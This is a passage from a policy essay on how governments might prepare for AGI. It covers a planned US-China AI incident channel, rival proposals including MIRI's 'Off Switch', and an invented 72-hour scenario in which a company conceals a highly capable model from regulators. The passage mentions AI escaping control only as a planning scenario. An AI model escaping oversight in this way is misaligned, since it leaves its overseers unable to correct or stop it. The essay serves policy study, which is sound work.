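In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (InfoCom, 2026) points out that the White House's announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would share. The two governments were still developing the channel on 12 November, according to *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026).

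Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need a domestic system that required companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He is surely right, since neither government can report an incident it doesn't know about. Other experts in the same article expect the channel to deal with accidents and attacks, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A peaceful announcement of AGI might frighten Beijing more than such an incident, so the two governments should agree that either can also use the channel to ask about a claim that AGI has been built.

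### Competing proposals

Nearly all of the main preparedness proposals call for governments to know more about frontier AI and to be able to test it. They differ on what governments should eventually do with that ability, and on how much governments should spend or restrict in the meantime.

Wasil and colleagues treated AI as an emergency-planning problem in 2024, before most of the events described here. They borrowed from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing when they will come or what form they will take. Their ten recommendations include formal response plans with triggers, regular drills and a dedicated emergency unit. Their three scenarios are an AI that escapes control, the theft of a model's weights, and the use of a public model to make biological weapons. All three start with a danger, so their plan is also less useful when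 a system is very capable but no such danger has appeared.

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock make the general case for preparing to regulate AI without regulating it yet. They think advanced AI will probably do more good than harm, but that nobody yet knows how to govern it and that competent institutions take years to build. They therefore recommend reporting rules, whistleblower protection, testing capacity and definitions that regulators can update. They claim this would place only negligible burdens on companies, so the cost would fall on taxpayers. That is plausible for a hotline or a team of government experts, but less so for the mandatory testing they also want governments to be able to carry out, which could delay a product.

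Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, are stricter about the burdens a measure may impose. They set five conditions for a "low-regret" measure. It should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, be cheap or clearly useful even if the danger never appears, avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. They want the law to require companies to disclose how they manage risk, but would leave disclosure of general scientific progress voluntary. If AI research became dangerously automated, they would want the government to encourage companies to move resources away from the riskiest work, though they aren't certain that the benefits of such "pacing" would outweigh its drawbacks.

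The FAS report came out of a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025. It calls planning, wargames, testing and information sharing "no-regrets" measures. Participants at the meeting doubted that a government-run Manhattan Project for AI would work, because private companies around the world do most of the research. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, helped to organise and fund the meeting, and the report says that participants don't necessarily endorse its options.

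Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would give more of the work to industry. Business Standard reports that he wants a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Companies would voluntarily submit their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release, and the government might later make this compulsory. This could appeal to Clayton, who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, FINRA's supervisor. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation.

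Such a body could pay enough to hire good testers, which governments find difficult. But the companies would be funding their own examiner, and a review before release would miss a system a company never planned to release.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants the most in place beforehand. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. They would then use it to impose a "Halt", a global moratorium that might last decades. They argue that even people who don't want a Halt should want humanity to be able to stop if it ever decides to.

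This is a reasonable argument for doing the research, but an Off Switch has risks of its own. Governments would have to monitor large numbers of specialised computer chips, including in countries that distrust one another, and whoever ran the system would gain a lot of power. Barnett and Scher rate the risk that their plan locks in a bad political order as medium, though they think the risks of every alternative are worse.

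MIRI and the Institute for Progress both want better ways to verify what other countries are doing with AI. The Institute also wants the United States to extend its lead over China, to buy time and gain leverage in negotiations, but MIRI fears that a national race for dominance would end in catastrophe. The same monitoring technology could serve either plan, so the two groups can work on it together for years before they have to settle their disagreement.

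### The first 72 hours

To see how the present arrangements fit together, suppose a newspaper publishes internal documents from an invented California company, Northgate, at 9 a.m. on Monday 14 December 2026. According to the documents, a Northgate model has spent four months doing the work of several hundred engineers with almost no supervision. By noon the company has confirmed that the documents are genuine. It says that it considers the model AGI, that it uses the model only for research, and that nothing has gone wrong.

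The government learns all this from the newspaper. Northgate had no incident to report, so the deadlines in SB 53 never started, and New York's law doesn't take effect until January. The process first stalled here, four months before anyone in Washington knew it existed.

Clayton calls the Force together on Monday afternoon. He knows whom to invite, which he wouldn't have known in September. But the members spend the evening arguing about whether this is an emergency. The agencies' definition of a control incident doesn't fit, because the model did what Northgate told it to. Some members want to treat the announcement as a publicity stunt because they remember Astra.

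On Tuesday morning the Force asks Northgate to let government experts test the model. Northgate agrees in principle, but its lawyers send a confidentiality agreement that would let the company review anything the testers publish. The two sides agree on terms that night, so testing starts 36 hours after the story broke. The testers have excellent tests of hacking ability but few ways to measure whether a model can run an engineering department.

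Meanwhile, one of Northgate's engineers knows that her colleagues quietly rewrote about a third of the model's work. The government would view the claim differently if it knew this. She works on data storage and isn't sure that California's whistleblower law covers her, so she says nothing.

On Wednesday, officials look for a way to make Northgate stop using the model while they check. Export controls would mainly lock out the company's foreign employees. The governor of California can't order a shutdown because his proposal isn't law. The White House asks for a voluntary pause, and Northgate replies that it will pause if its three main rivals do, but nobody has the authority to make them pause.

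Suppose the Chinese government starts asking on Monday whether the American military controls the model. If the incident channel between the two governments still isn't running, the question goes through the embassy, and several departments have to approve the reply. Beijing gets an answer on Thursday, after two American officials have given different accounts on television.

By 9 a.m. on Thursday, the testers have had the model for 36 hours. They can confirm that it is very good at programming, but the government still can't say whether Northgate's main claim is true. If an access agreement, a stock of tasks and a trained team had been ready on Monday, testing could have begun by 3 p.m. that day, giving the testers 66 hours instead of 36. An interview programme might also have found the engineer.

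The example is a deliberately difficult case. A real company might call Clayton months in advance and welcome his testers, as Anthropic gave government organisations early access to Mythos. Officials can also informally pressure a company that hopes to sell to the government. But almost every delay in the story occurs only if Northgate doesn't cooperate, and a company that had concealed its model for four months would be unlikely to cooperate voluntarily.

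### Objections

People who distrust governments more than AI companies may think emergency powers are the greater danger. A president could use a shutdown order to punish a company that had refused a military contract, or to protect a friend's company from a better product. Emergency powers can also last for decades. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. President Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force more than 45 years later.

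The Iran emergency is a good argument against letting the person who holds a power decide whether to keep it. It is a weaker argument against sunset clauses that require a vote of Congress, though legislators can also renew powers out of habit. A government without a suitable power may use an unsuitable one, as the directive against Fable 5 showed. A narrow law with a time limit and a right of appeal would have given Anthropic more protection. But such a law would help only if it replaced the improvised powers, since a president could otherwise still choose whichever power has the fewest limits.

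Another worry is that planning for one dramatic day will distract governments from harms that build up slowly, such as lost jobs or growing dependence on a few companies. FAS similarly says that the risks emerge gradually and don't depend on a single milestone. But most of the measures above would be useful anyway. Incident reports, protected whistleblowers and independent testers would help a government understand gradual change as well as sudden change. For each measure, governments can ask whether it would be worth its cost if Day 0 never came. Independent testers clearly would be. A standstill agreement and a draft press statement would not, but they cost very little.

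This reply doesn't fully answer the worry, because officials' attention is limited too. A Force that spends its 120 days on rogue agents won't design unemployment insurance. Another department has to do that, and legislators should not treat emergency planning as a substitute.

Early rules may also define their target wrongly, as Britain's 1990 definition of an embryo did. An AI law based on the computing power used in training would not cover a system that reached AGI with little of it. Winter and Bullock would let regulators update the definitions, and Hassabis would have his standards body revise its tests every quarter.

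But flexible definitions increase the risk of abuse, since an agency that can redefine what it regulates can extend its own power. Legislators could reduce this conflict by giving agencies more flexibility in collecting information than in using coercion. For example, an agency might be allowed to change which models a company has to report, since a mistake would only create some paperwork, while only the legislature could change which models the government can shut down.
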